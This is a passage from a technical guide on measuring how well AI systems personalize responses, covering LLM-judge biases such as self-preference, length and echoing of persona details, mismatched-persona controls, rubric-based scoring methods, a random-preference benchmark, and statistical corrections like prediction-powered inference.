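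Researchers can design experiments to limit the effect of this bias. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark based on long real conversations, uses the same model to write responses in all five conditions it compares, so a judge's bias toward that model's style affects all five. Using one model to write both the generic and the personalized response likewise limits bias in the measured personalization gain, but some bias remains if the persona changes how typical of the model the response sounds. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) has a model write personas and play the users, but it takes the correct preferences from the original plan, not from a judge. Judges from three labs only label what each user turn reveals, and a preference counts if at least two of them name it.

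### Measuring the preference of a persona judge

A developer can run the column comparison on persona-fit scores, but the judge's general generosity, a_j, no longer cancels out because ratings don't have to average 0.5. In the medical study, GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than outsiders did but gave them 0.75 points fewer out of 5. Comparing raw scores would have suggested that it was biased against itself.

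In an invented example, two systems, one built on model A and the other on model B, answer the same prompts for the same users, and judges from three model families rate the responses out of 10.

| Judge | System A | System B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | 7.9 | 7.1 | 0.8 |
| Family B | 6.4 | 6.2 | 0.2 |
| Family C | 7.0 | 6.5 | 0.5 |

Judge A scores system A 1.5 points higher than judge B does, but it also scores system B 0.9 points higher. The 0.6-point difference is the two judges' family preferences combined. With only these two judges, the developer can't tell which is biased, or whether both are. If judge C favours neither system, the true lead is 0.5 points, and judges A and B each distort it by 0.3 in favour of their own family. Ratings from the users would be a better tiebreaker than judge C.

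The test should use the real persona prompt, since a lift measured on general prompts may not carry over. Repeating the test with personas from a different source, ideally the users themselves, also helps. If judge A's distortion is 0.1 points with personas the users wrote and 0.3 with personas model A wrote, using the same model to write the personas and judge the responses is adding to the bias.

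A lift can also come from a bias the developer has already measured. For example, models in the judge's family may tend to name persona attributes, and the judge may score such mentions higher. Adding the measured bias for mentions to the family lift would then count the same points twice.

### Choosing the judge

The simplest protection is to use a judge from a model family that wasn't used to write the responses or the persona. This costs nothing extra and is the sensible default for most projects. However, a developer comparing systems from two families has to find a third, and the best model in that family may be a weaker judge. Families also aren't fully separate, because developers train models on other models' outputs. Pombal and colleagues note that most models are probably related to some degree.

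A balanced panel averages the scores of one judge from each family among the systems under test. If all the judges favour their own families equally, the preferences cancel. On an unbalanced panel, a system whose family has a judge gains an advantage over one whose family has none. In the example, a panel of judges A and C would give system A a lead of 0.65 instead of 0.5. Awuni and colleagues found that a panel with one judge from a candidate's family reached a different result from the balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons. Some of these differences may not come from family preference, since any change of judges changes some verdicts.

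If neither option is practical, the developer can keep the judge and publish its family lift, measured on the same task, next to the result. If the lift is 0.3 points, a lead of 0.8 is still convincing, but a lead of 0.2 is not. When human ratings are available to estimate the bias, Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest subtracting it from the scores.

Panels of judges reduce self-preference but don't eliminate it. In the coding tests, a majority vote of five judges lowered the ratio for GPT-5's outputs from 20 to 4, and for Claude Sonnet's from 1.8 to 1.3. Some bias remains because the judges' preferences are unequal and because they share mistakes. On coding tests that every model had failed, the five judges tended to mark the same failures as passes.

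Shared mistakes also make a large panel equivalent to a smaller number of independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated that its nine judges were worth 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case.

In persona-fit scoring, the judges also share a persona, so a panel cannot make up for errors or gaps in that persona, and neither can a group of human readers. If the judges all favour long responses, flattery or explicit mentions of the persona, averaging their scores preserves that bias and makes the result look more certain.

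## Designing a score that the biases cannot move

Measuring a bias and subtracting it works only for biases the developer thinks to test. A developer can also design the score so that a bias cancels out, even if nobody has measured it. The designs below do this to different degrees, and none cancels every bias.

### Scoring the response against the wrong persona

The simplest design is the mismatched-persona control. The judge scores the response to the nurse twice, once with her persona and once with another user's, and the developer subtracts the second score from the first. A judge that favors long responses will probably add the same number of points for length with either persona, so those points cancel.

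To see what cancels, it helps to write the score of response r with persona p as a sum:

S(r, p) = Q(r) + F(r, p) + E(r, p)

Q is the quality of the response, including any points the judge gives for length, warmth or its own family's style regardless of the persona. F is the true fit, and E is the credit for echoing the persona. If p′ is the other user's persona, the difference is:

S(r, p) − S(r, p′) = [F(r, p) − F(r, p′)] + [E(r, p) − E(r, p′)]

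Q drops out but E does not, because a mention of the nurse's job matches her persona but not the other user's. The table shows invented scores for her question about a sore back, with the retired surveyor as the other user.

| Response | Nurse's persona | Surveyor's persona | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic stretches | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| The same stretches, padded and warmer | 6.5 | 6.5 | 0.0 |
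| The same stretches, with "As a night-shift nurse" | 6.2 | 4.4 | 1.8 |
| Stretches she can do at work, with no mention of her job | 6.4 | 5.0 | 1.4 |

The padded response scored highest with the nurse's persona, and the subtraction correctly reduces its score to zero. But the response that only echoes her job now scores higher than the one that helps her. The judge marks the echoing response down under the surveyor's persona for naming the wrong job, and subtracting that lower score leaves a larger difference. Zhang and colleagues found that several open-weight judges reward mentions, so this could easily happen in practice. A developer who uses the control should therefore repeat the four-version test on the differences as well as on the raw scores.

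Treating the score as a sum is a simplifying assumption. If the line "Likes short answers" overrides a judge's bias toward length, a long response gains points only when it is scored against the surveyor's persona, and part of the length bias remains. Scores are also capped at 10, so a response already near the maximum can gain little from the right persona.

Even when the assumption holds, the difference measures only how much better the response suits this user than another one. If the nurse and the surveyor are both vegetarians with no oven, an excellent list of recipes for the nurse could get a difference of zero. The control therefore can't replace the ordinary personalization gain and should be reported alongside it.

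### Choosing the other persona

*Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) studied a related control without a judge, in which the system gets another user's history. A language model sorted news articles into 15 categories with the help of six earlier articles from the same user. When it got a random user's history instead, its accuracy fell from 79.4% to 69.2%, a drop that looks like evidence of strong personalization.

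Most of that 10.1-point gap came from a change of topic. It shrank to 3.6 points when a similar user's history replaced the random user's, and to 0.9 with an artificial history that matched the user's own in categories and wording. A random user's history was worse than no history (74.5%), so more than half of the gap was harm done by the wrong history. For users the model had not seen in training, their own history beat a similar user's by only 0.65 points, which could be chance.

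A random persona could mislead a developer in the same way. If the other user is a chef with three ovens who loves steak, almost any list of meatless hob recipes will score very differently for the two users. Comparing against a copy of the nurse's persona with one line changed, for example to "has an oven", shows whether the response and the judge take account of that fact. A random persona is still useful for checking whether the system personalizes at all.

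*Less Is Personal* (2026) uses controls of several strengths, from swapping whole profiles to replacing single records with similar ones from other users. It also checks whether the matching procedure could create an apparent effect on its own. The equivalent check for a judge is to have it score generic responses with both personas. Their writer knew nothing about either user, so a large average difference in scores must come from the personas or the prompts.

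Some personas may make a judge more generous. Suppose the judge adds a point to everything it scores with the surveyor's persona. The nurse's response gets 8 with her persona and 6 with his, and the surveyor's response gets 9 with his persona and 5 with hers. The differences are 2 and 4. Both would be 3 without the extra point, so the average is still 3. In a larger test, this generosity cancels out of the average if each persona is used once as the right one and once as the wrong one.

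The control also works with comparisons. The nurse and the surveyor ask the same question, and the system writes a response for each. The judge picks the better response for the nurse's persona and then for the surveyor's, and the developer counts how often it picks the one written for that persona. A judge that always picks the longer response is right for one persona and wrong for the other, so it scores exactly 50%. The same is true of any other preference that ignores the persona. Comparisons also suit this task because, as Liu and colleagues found, judges detect misused user details much more often in comparisons than in separate ratings.

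Subtracting the rating for a mismatched persona from the rating for the stated persona adds noise. If the random errors in the two ratings are independent and equally large, the standard deviation of the difference is 41% larger than that of one rating. Subtracting the average rating for five mismatched personas instead reduces the increase to about 10%.

No version of the control helps if the judge can't use the persona information. In a test by He and colleagues, the judge did better with a person's own example verdicts than with other people's for 20 of 21 people on helpfulness, but for only 15 of 21 on harmlessness. A single example gave almost no advantage. For the remaining people, any difference between scores given the right and the wrong information would be mostly noise.

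### Separating use from mention

Subtraction doesn't remove the effect of echoing from the score, so the judge's instructions have to deal with it. *LUNAR* (2026), a benchmark based on logs of user behaviour, has the judge give separate scores for coverage and depth. Coverage depends on whether the response addresses the user's needs and constraints, and depth on whether it uses the evidence about the user to improve on generic advice. A response that names the nurse's job and then lists standard stretches might score well on coverage but should score badly on depth.

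*SaliMory* (2026) splits the judgement into steps. The judge first decides whether the response uses personal information. If it does, the judge grades that use as good, basic or bad, and a good grade requires more than inserting facts about the user. If it doesn't, the judge checks whether relevant memories could have improved the response. The judge's reported accuracy, presumably against human labels, was 91% on one dataset and 89% on another, with kappas of 0.71 and 0.69.

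If a response adapts to the persona without saying so, the judge could overlook the adaptation in the first step and then wrongly report a missed opportunity.

### Yes-or-no criteria from the user's history

Before a judge can use a rubric, someone has to find the criteria that matter to this user. Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation*, train a model to do this. Their model reads up to ten texts the user has written and produces a list of yes-or-no criteria. The score of a response is the share of criteria it meets:

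S = (1/m) × [I₁ + I₂ + … + I_m]

Here m is the number of criteria, and I_j is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't. If the nurse's rubric has five criteria, such as "gives the answer in the first sentence", and a response meets four of them, it scores 0.8.

Three principles guide the design:

- **Representativeness.** The criteria should cover the main preferences in the user's history, with one preference in each criterion.
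- **User-consistency.** A criterion should hold across the user's texts. At the strictest setting, the method deletes any criterion that even one of the texts in the history fails.
- **Discriminativeness.** The criteria should tell the user's own writing apart from good text by a model.

The training reward enforces discriminativeness. Qiu and colleagues take a text by the user that the rubric writer has not seen and five texts that models wrote for the same task. Both versions of their reward include this product over the five rivals:

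Γ = product of logistic[20 × (score of the user's text − score of the rival)]

In training, each criterion contributes the judge's probability of "yes" instead of 1 or 0. Γ is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03, if the user's text and all five rivals score the same, and 0.88⁵, or about 0.53, if the user's text leads each rival by 0.1. A rubric that every text passes therefore gets very little reward. When the researchers left Γ out, the model wrote about ten criteria per user, and on Amazon reviews practically every text met all of them.

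The table shows how often a text met every criterion in the user's rubric. The trained rubric writer is based on Qwen3-8B and the untrained one is the much larger Qwen3-235B.

| Task | Rubric writer | User's own text | Best-scoring model | Model without the user's history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | Untrained | 79.4% | 78.7% | 25.6% |
| Amazon reviews | Trained | 93.1% | 90.5% | 27.2% |
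| Reddit posts | Untrained | 84.0% | 83.6% | 37.1% |
| Reddit posts | Trained | 84.8% | 77.0% | 21.9% |
| News headlines | Untrained | 76.5% | 78.7% | 63.6% |
| News headlines | Trained | 83.2% | 81.4% | 33.1% |

The trained rubrics easily separate the user's text from a generic one, but they score it only 1.8 to 7.8 points above text from the best-scoring model. That model had learned from users' texts, so it may simply imitate them well. An ordinary judge that read the same history and gave an overall rating did worse. Its ratings were reasonable on reviews, but it scored some generic Reddit posts above the users' own and showed no clear pattern on headlines.

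Whether the criteria capture individual taste is less certain. Training compares a person's writing with models' writing, so the rubric writer could succeed partly by listing signs of human writing. The competing responses in training also came from the same methods as most of those in the test. A version of the mismatched control would help test this by using the nurse's rubric to score the surveyor's review of the same film. If his review scores as well as hers, the rubric describes people in general.

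The method also learns from what users write, which may differ from what they like to read. The nurse may type in lower case without wanting recipes in lower case. Her writing is the right evidence for a system that drafts emails in her name. If the system answers her questions, the developer should instead use responses she has chosen.

Each user needs a fairly long history. On Amazon reviews, the user's own text trailed the best model's by 0.7 points with two earlier texts, but led by 0.2 with five, 1.9 with eight and 2.6 with ten. More criteria did not help. A version of the reward that encouraged longer lists raised the average from 4.0 to 6.6 criteria per user, but the user's own text then passed slightly less often than the best model's.

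Yes-or-no criteria should reduce the effect of length and flattery, because unrelated extra text does not help a response meet a criterion about tone or structure. But a long response has more chances to meet a criterion that requires specific content. Pombal and colleagues also found that judges still show some self-preference even when a program can check the criteria.

### PREF and ExPerT

Two other methods divide the judgement into smaller parts but need different inputs. PREF, from Fu and colleagues, takes the question, the user's profile and the response. It reorders a general list of criteria for the user and can add new ones. It was tested on 200 multiple-choice questions that relate to a user's preference without mentioning it, such as a request for Japanese dishes from someone who dislikes fish. PREF ranked the right answer first 92 to 98% of the time, depending on the model.

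A one-line reminder to consider the preference reached 84 to 91%, but Fu and colleagues took those figures from an earlier paper and did not rerun the test on their 200 questions. In the personal step, GPT-4.1 Mini added less than one criterion per question to a general list of about ten, and about a quarter of the additions were things to avoid. Because most of the list rewards general quality, including completeness, a judge with verbosity bias could still favour long responses. Fu and colleagues also acknowledge that the scoring model may have its own biases.

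Salemi, Killingback and Zamani (2025), in *ExPerT*, require a text that the user actually wrote for the same task. Their judge splits that text and the generated one into topics, matches the topics, and checks whether the matched passages agree in content and style. The final score combines precision (P), the share of the generated text's topics that match, with recall (R), the share of the user's topics that match:

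F = 2PR / (P + R)

If two of the generated text's four topics match two of the user's three, precision is 0.5, recall is 0.67 and the F score is 0.57. Padding a response with topics that don't match the user's lowers its precision, and so lowers its F score.

ExPerT agreed with people's choices in 74% of 100 pairs, compared with 69% for the best older metric, a difference that could be due to chance. The annotators were choosing the text closer to the user's own, so the result shows that ExPerT measures resemblance to that text. It also resisted crude self-praise. Adding a sentence calling the answer the best possible raised another metric's scores by up to 24.3% but lowered ExPerT's by up to 43.2%.

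Salemi and colleagues also had a system write from randomly swapped profiles. Responses based on the wrong profile scored lower on average, although, as in the news experiment, part of that drop may come from a change of topic. The average score fell in a straight line as the share of swaps rose, but the straight line is not evidence in itself, because mixing two groups with different averages always produces one.

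ExPerT needs the user's own text, so it suits systems that write on the user's behalf, while PREF can score a response to almost any question.

### Random preferences and a baseline of zero

The Arbitrary Preference Mapping benchmark (APM), from Spohn and colleagues, makes most of the judge's bias irrelevant by assigning preferences at random. Each simulated user has attributes, such as enthusiastic, anxious or verbose, that affect how they write prompts. An attribute is +1 if the user shows it, −1 if they show its opposite and 0 if it doesn't apply. Responses have principles, such as persuasive, casual or elaborate. The main experiments use ten attributes and ten principles.

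A hidden table of numbers, C, links the two. In one run, enthusiastic users may prefer persuasive responses. In the next, they may dislike them, or care only about whether a response is casual. If a_i is the user's value for attribute i, the user's preference for principle j is the sum of C_ji × a_i over all attributes. The judge never sees the user. It only rates from 1 to 10 how strongly response y follows each principle, and this rating is J_j(y). The reward is:

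r = sum over j of (preference for principle j) × J_j(y)

A simple example has one attribute, enthusiastic, and one principle, persuasive. A coin toss sets C, the sign of the reward, to +1 or −1. If a system ignores the user and writes a response that the judge rates 7 for persuasiveness, its reward is +7 or −7, which averages zero. If a biased judge rates the same response 9, the reward is +9 or −9, which still averages zero.

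A system that has learned the link from users' feedback can do better. It writes a persuasive response (rated 8) when C is +1 and a restrained one (rated 3) when C is −1. Its rewards are +8 and −3, which average 2.5.

The theorem covers any number of attributes and principles. It assumes that every entry of C averages zero across runs, and that C is independent of the user's attributes, the prompt and the response. A system that ignores the user's history then has an expected reward of zero, whatever the judge's bias. The proof takes four steps:

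1. Multiply out the reward. It becomes a sum of terms C_ji × a_i × J_j(y), one for each pair of attribute and principle.
2. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so it is enough to show that each term has an expected value of zero.
3. C is independent of everything else in the term, so the expected value splits into a product: E[C_ji] × E[a_i × J_j(y)].
4. E[C_ji] is zero, so the product is zero. The judge's bias can change only the other factor.

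The proof assumes only that C and the response are independent, so a system that reads the history but has no information about C also averages zero. Such a system can't score well by relying on stereotypes. If it guesses that verbose users want long answers, for example, it will be wrong as often as it is right.

Spohn and colleagues also prove that a system that ignores the user wins exactly 50% of its comparisons with another such system, if ties count as half a win. The proof needs a slightly stronger assumption, that a user's set of preferences is as likely as its opposite. Reversing every preference turns each win into a loss, so wins and losses are equally likely. An average of zero wouldn't guarantee this. If C were +3 a quarter of the time and −1 otherwise, it would average zero, but the more persuasive of two responses to an enthusiastic user would win only 25% of the time.

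### What systems score on the benchmark

The researchers trained on 4,000 simulated users and tested on 1,000, each with a history of two prompts. In routing, a small classifier predicts the user's strongest preference from the history and adds an instruction such as "be persuasive" to the prompt. In retrieval, the system finds three training users with similar histories and gives the model either examples of responses they liked and disliked or summaries of their preferences. For users with one attribute, the table shows the ratio of wins to losses against a non-personalized response, with the average difference in reward in brackets.

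| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 1.01 (+0.01) | 1.04 (+0.02) |
| Retrieval with examples | 0.99 (+0.01) | 1.17 (+0.22) |
| Retrieval with summaries | 0.98 (−0.02) | 1.16 (+0.26) |
| Routing | 1.40 (+0.65) | 1.79 (+1.11) |
| Routing with the true preference supplied | 1.64 (+1.00) | 2.88 (+1.93) |

The first row has a ratio close to 1 and a difference close to 0, as the theory predicts. Retrieval helped only the larger model. Spohn and colleagues suggest that the smaller model couldn't use the retrieved information, and also note that similar histories often shared a topic but not a style.

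Routing improved with more evidence. Qwen's gain from routing rose from 0.38 with 500 training users to 1.11 with 4,000, and from 0.76 with one prompt of history to 1.50 with four. Even with the true preference supplied, Qwen won only about 74% of decided comparisons, partly because short factual answers leave little room for style.

A model can score well on style while getting worse in other ways. Routing lowered Qwen's accuracy by 10.5 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and by 14.1 points on a test of age bias, so developers need to check correctness and fairness separately.

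### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem determines the score of systems that ignore the user, but it doesn't show that the judge scores personalized responses accurately. In the one-attribute example, the system that learned the link averaged 2.5 because the judge rated its two responses 8 and 3. A judge that barely notices persuasion might rate them 6 and 5, for an average of 0.5, and one that exaggerates the difference might rate them 10 and 1, for an average of 4.5. A system that ignores the user would average zero with all three judges. For the same reason, the near-midpoint scores of responses that only pretended to know the user, on a sign-balanced version of this score, are little evidence that the judge is accurate.

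Spohn and colleagues chose their judge, gpt-oss-120b, partly because its ratings for following a principle and for avoiding it tended to move in opposite directions. This tests whether the judge is consistent, but a consistent judge can still be wrong about what people find persuasive. The same model also wrote the users' prompts and supplied the scores used in training, so routing may have learned each style as this judge scores it.

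The users and their tastes are artificial too. A high score shows that a system can learn an unfamiliar link between how people write and what they want, but not that a real enthusiastic user would like the result. A system also gets no credit for sensible guesses about real people. The benchmark covers only style, so it can't test whether the nurse's recipes need an oven.

A developer can still borrow the method for stated preferences. The developer adds the line "Likes short answers" to a random half of the test personas and "Likes full explanations" to the other half. The judge doesn't see the personas and rates only how detailed each response is. The developer then averages the ratings, counting them as positive for users who like full explanations and negative for users who like short answers. A system that ignores the added line averages zero, even if the judge overrates detail in every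 response.

### Comparing the designs

The table shows which of the four biases each design removes, reduces or leaves unchanged, with the length-controlled win rate for comparison. Most entries are inferences from how the scores work, not measurements.

| Design | Explicit mentions | Length | Flattery and polish | Own model family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched-persona control | Untouched, and can get worse | Removed, if the judge's taste for length is the same with every persona | Removed for general warmth and polish; untouched for agreement with the persona's opinions | Removed for style; untouched for assumptions shared with the model that wrote the persona |
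| Preference-aware rubrics | Reduced, unless a criterion calls for a mention | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced |
| PREF | Reduced at best | Untouched where the criteria reward completeness | Reduced at best | Untouched |
| ExPerT | Reduced, if the user's own text has no such mention | Reduced, because extra topics lower precision | Reduced | Reduced at best |
| Length-controlled win rate | Untouched, apart from the words they add | Removed, along with users' real tastes in length | Untouched | Untouched |
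| APM, system that ignores the user | Removed | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| APM, personalized system | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced |

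## Correcting the score against real users and reporting it

Some bias remains whatever the design, so a developer has to ask some of the intended users for verdicts, measure how far the judge's verdicts differ from theirs, and adjust the result. This requires a validation sample, which is a set of response pairs that both the judge and the users compare.

### Collecting the users' verdicts

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, in which people judged responses to their own prompts, offers a practical model. Each session took about half an hour, at $14 an hour. A similar procedure for persona-fit scores has six steps:

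1. Fix the number of users, and of pairs per user, in advance. Draw the users at random from the people the system serves, and draw each user's prompts at random from those they really asked.
2. Generate a generic and a personalized response to each prompt. If the report compares several systems, give each one the same number of pairs.
3. Show the responses as A and B in random order, without revealing which is personalized. (A response that opens with "As a night-shift nurse" gives itself away, so the blinding is never perfect.)
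4. Ask which response the user would rather receive and how strongly. The instructions shouldn't suggest that more personalization is better.
5. Show some pairs again a few days later, in reverse order and with the earlier choices hidden. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), a study of how similar models' responses are, did this and also included pairs of identical responses, to catch raters who weren't reading.
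6. Run the judge on the same pairs with exactly the prompt it uses in the full evaluation.

Spreading the sample over systems matters because users' verdicts can differ a lot between them. In the memory study, when the instruction was simply to use relevant memories, people preferred Claude Opus 5's response with memories in 48.1% of judgements and the one without in 36.5%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 30.7% with memories and 59.5% without, so an average over the two systems would be inaccurate for both.

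The repeated pairs show how well any judge could do. Participants in that study repeated 68% of their choices overall, 73.9% of the strong ones and 58.6% of the slight ones. Suppose each choice independently matches the user's settled preference with probability c. Two choices on the same pair then agree with probability c² + (1 − c)², which equals 0.68 when c is 0.8. A judge that predicted every settled preference correctly would still agree with a single choice only about 80% of the time, so a measured agreement of 75% would be close to the maximum.

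### Counting users as well as pairs

A user who dislikes a familiar tone may reject the personalized response in all four pairs she judges. Those four verdicts mostly reflect that one preference, so a formula that treats them as independent makes the error bars too narrow.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which social scientists developed for this problem. For a win rate, the calculation subtracts the average from each verdict (1 if the user favours the personalized response, 0 if not) and adds up the results for each user. If D₁ is the total for the first user, D₂ for the second and so on, and n is the number of pairs, then:

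Standard error = (1/n) × √(D₁² + D₂² + …)

If the average is 0.57, a user who favours the personalized response four times has deviations totalling 4 × 0.43 = 1.72, which adds 1.72² = 2.96 to the sum under the root. Four different users with one such verdict each would together add 0.74. On three benchmarks with related questions, Miller found clustered standard errors 1.1, 1.9 and 3.1 times as large as the ordinary ones.

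Adding users therefore reduces the margin of error more than adding pairs per user. Suppose the win rate is 57% and the correlation between two verdicts from the same user is 0.2 (an invented figure). With 200 pairs, the margin of error is about 7 points if every pair comes from a different user, 9 points with 50 users and 15 points with ten.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that standard formulas, including the clustered one, give unreliable intervals with fewer than a few hundred data points, and it favours a Bayesian model that includes the clusters. A simpler option is a bootstrap like the one in the Python library *evalci* (2026). It draws users at random with replacement, keeps all of each user's pairs, and recalculates the result a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. This method also works for the corrections below, though with ten or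 twenty users the interval can still be too narrow.

### Correcting a win rate from the judge's error rates

Suppose a judge favours the personalized response in 70% of 2,000 pairs. The developer also has a validation sample of 200 other pairs, drawn at random from the same traffic, with these invented results:

| | Judge favours personalized | Judge does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User favours personalized | 97 | 17 | 114 |
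| User does not | 43 | 43 | 86 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

The judge favours the personalized response in 85% of the pairs where users do (97 of 114) and in 50% of the pairs where users don't (43 of 86). Its false negative rate is therefore 15% and its false positive rate is 50%. A tie, whether from the user or the judge, counts as not favouring the personalized response.

Call the first share a, the second b, and the true win rate among users w. The judge favours the personalized response either correctly, in a share a of the w pairs, or wrongly, in a share b of the rest. Its overall rate p is therefore:

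p = a × w + b × (1 − w)

Solving for w gives the correction:

w = (p − b) / (a − b) = (0.70 − 0.50) / (0.85 − 0.50) = 57%

Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* and point out that the direction of the error depends on the true rate. This judge overestimates the win rate when the true rate is below 77% and underestimates it when the true rate is above that.

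The corrected figure is much less certain than the raw one. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance, where n is the number of judged pairs, m₁ the number of validated pairs in which users favour the personalized response, and m₀ the number in which they don't:

Variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − w)² × b(1 − b)/m₀ + w² × a(1 − a)/m₁] / (a − b)²

In the example, the margin of error is about 18 points, so the true win rate could be anywhere from 39% to 75%. Most of that margin comes from dividing by a − b, which is only 0.35. If the judge were nearly as likely to favour the personalized response when users disliked it as when they liked it, a − b would be close to zero and the result would be meaningless.

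Lee and colleagues tested the method on votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1 Mini as the judge and a tenth of the votes as the validation sample. The method removed most of the bias for all six models. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95 to 99% of the time but were 18 to 27 points wide.

They also asked whether the developer would do better to ignore the judge and average the users' verdicts. When the judge is equally accurate on both kinds of pair, this correction can beat the users' average only if the judge is right more than about 85% of the time. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1 Mini was on the easier AlpacaEval. In the example, the 200 user verdicts alone give 57% (114/200), with a margin of error of only 7 points.

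### Prediction-powered inference

The error-rate correction wastes information, because it uses the users' verdicts only to learn about the judge. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, uses them more directly. It takes the judge's average on many pairs and adds the average difference between user and judge on the validated ones:

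Estimate = judge's average on all pairs + average of (user − judge) on validated pairs

In the example, users favoured the personalized response in 57% of the validated pairs and the judge favoured it in 70%, a difference of −13 points. The corrected estimate is 70 − 13 = 57%. The method also works for ratings. If the judge's average personalization gain is 1.2 points, and users' gains on the validated prompts are 0.9 points lower than the judge's, the corrected gain is 0.3 points.

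The variance of the corrected score is the variance of the user-judge differences divided by the number of validated pairs, plus the variance of the judge's verdicts divided by the number of judged pairs. If the judge is accurate, the differences are small and a few users are enough. If the judge is poor, the differences can vary more than the users' verdicts do, and the interval then becomes wider than it would be without the judge.

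Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fixed this by adding a weight, λ:

Estimate = users' average + λ × (judge's average on all pairs − judge's average on validated pairs)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 leaves out the judge's scores. The data determine the best weight, which falls towards 0 as the judge gets worse. The table shows the results of every method on the invented data, with all pairs treated as independent.

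| Method | Win rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 70% | ±2.0 points |
| Error-rate correction | 57% | ±17.7 |
| Users alone | 57% | ±6.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 57% | ±7.6 |
| The same with the best weight (0.37) | 57% | ±6.4 |

Using the judge alone gives by far the narrowest interval, but that interval excludes the right answer. With the best weight, 2,000 judged pairs improve the estimate only as much as 30 more user verdicts would. A better judge would help far more. If a were 95% and b 10%, the margin would fall to 4 points, and the 200 user verdicts combined with the judge would give as precise an estimate as nearly 600 would alone.

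The order of the corrected methods in this table holds beyond this example. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than the error-rate correction. They also show that, for yes-or-no verdicts, the weighted version is as precise as any method can be without further assumptions.

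These results depend on how the developer chose the validated pairs. If the pairs come from last month, when the system won less often, prediction-powered inference will be biased. Lee and colleagues show that the error-rate correction is still valid in that case, provided the judge's error rates haven't changed. That assumption is risky for persona fit, because a new version of the system may mention the persona more often or write longer responses, and either could change the error rates. When the developer can collect a fresh random sample, it is better to do so and use the weighted method.

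Two other shortcuts can invalidate the interval. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns against using the same data to train the predictor and to correct it, because this makes the errors look smaller than they are. A developer who used some users' verdicts to choose the judge's prompt or set its certainty threshold needs different verdicts for the correction. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most of these methods assume earlier verdicts don't influence which pairs people see next. Collecting verdicts until the result looks convincing breaks that assumption.

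### Why each system needs its own correction

A developer comparing two systems may estimate the judge's error rates once and use them for both to save money. This fails if the judge's biases favour one system more than the other. In an invented example, system X adapts its responses to the persona without saying so, while system Y mostly echoes the persona. The judge is more likely to favour Y's responses, whether or not users like them. The developer validates 100 pairs from each system.

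| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Users favour it over the generic response | 60% | 50% |
| Judge favours it where users do (a) | 80% | 90% |
| Judge favours it where users do not (b) | 40% | 60% |
| Judge's raw win rate | 64% | 75% |
| Corrected with pooled rates (85% and 51%) | 39% | 71% |
| Corrected with the system's own rates | 60% | 50% |

Users prefer X by 10 points, but the judge scores Y 11 points higher, and the pooled correction turns that into a 33-point lead for Y. Applying the same a and b to both systems subtracts the same number from each score and divides both by the same number, so the correction cannot reverse the judge's order, and it widens the gap. Pooled prediction-powered inference has a milder version of this fault because it adds the same amount to both systems, which leaves the judge's 11-point gap unchanged.

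*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which correcting a judge's scores made the estimate worse. Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33.0 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49 points. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence but gave an interval more than 100 points wide. Weighted prediction-powered inference with separate samples correctly put Gemma ahead, but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points.

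Fiedler recommends reporting a − b for each system, along with the difference between the two values. In the biology case, that difference would have been a clear warning, because a − b was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's. But similar values don't make a shared correction safe. On mathematics questions, where the two models were practically equal and the difference in a − b could have been due to chance, the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. This check could also miss echoing, because a − b would not change if echoing raised both a and b by 10 points. A developer should therefore compare a and b separately.

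Correcting each system's score separately requires separate user verdicts, and a substantial change to a system requires new ones. If only the judge changes, the developer can reuse the existing verdicts by having the new judge score the pairs that users have already compared. The developer can also reduce the number of verdicts needed by giving both systems the same prompts from the same users and analysing the difference on each prompt. In an example by Miller, where the correlation between two models' scores was 0.5, this cut the variance by a third. If the developer only wants to know which of two systems, X or Y, users prefer, it is simpler to have users compare X's responses directly with Y's.

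Error rates can also differ between groups of users. On offensiveness ratings, Mehrotra and colleagues found that confidence intervals computed from GPT-5.2's uncorrected ratings contained an age group's true average only 11.7% of the time, compared with 95% after prediction-powered correction. They also collected more human ratings from the groups for which the model seemed least accurate. On politeness ratings, this reduced the average error for people aged 50 and over from 13.6 to 11.2 points, but raised the average error across all age groups from 6.4 to 7.1. This kind of sampling makes sense only when accuracy for the hardest group matters most, and the developer then has to weight the verdicts to correct for the unequal sampling.

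### How the choice of raters changes the result

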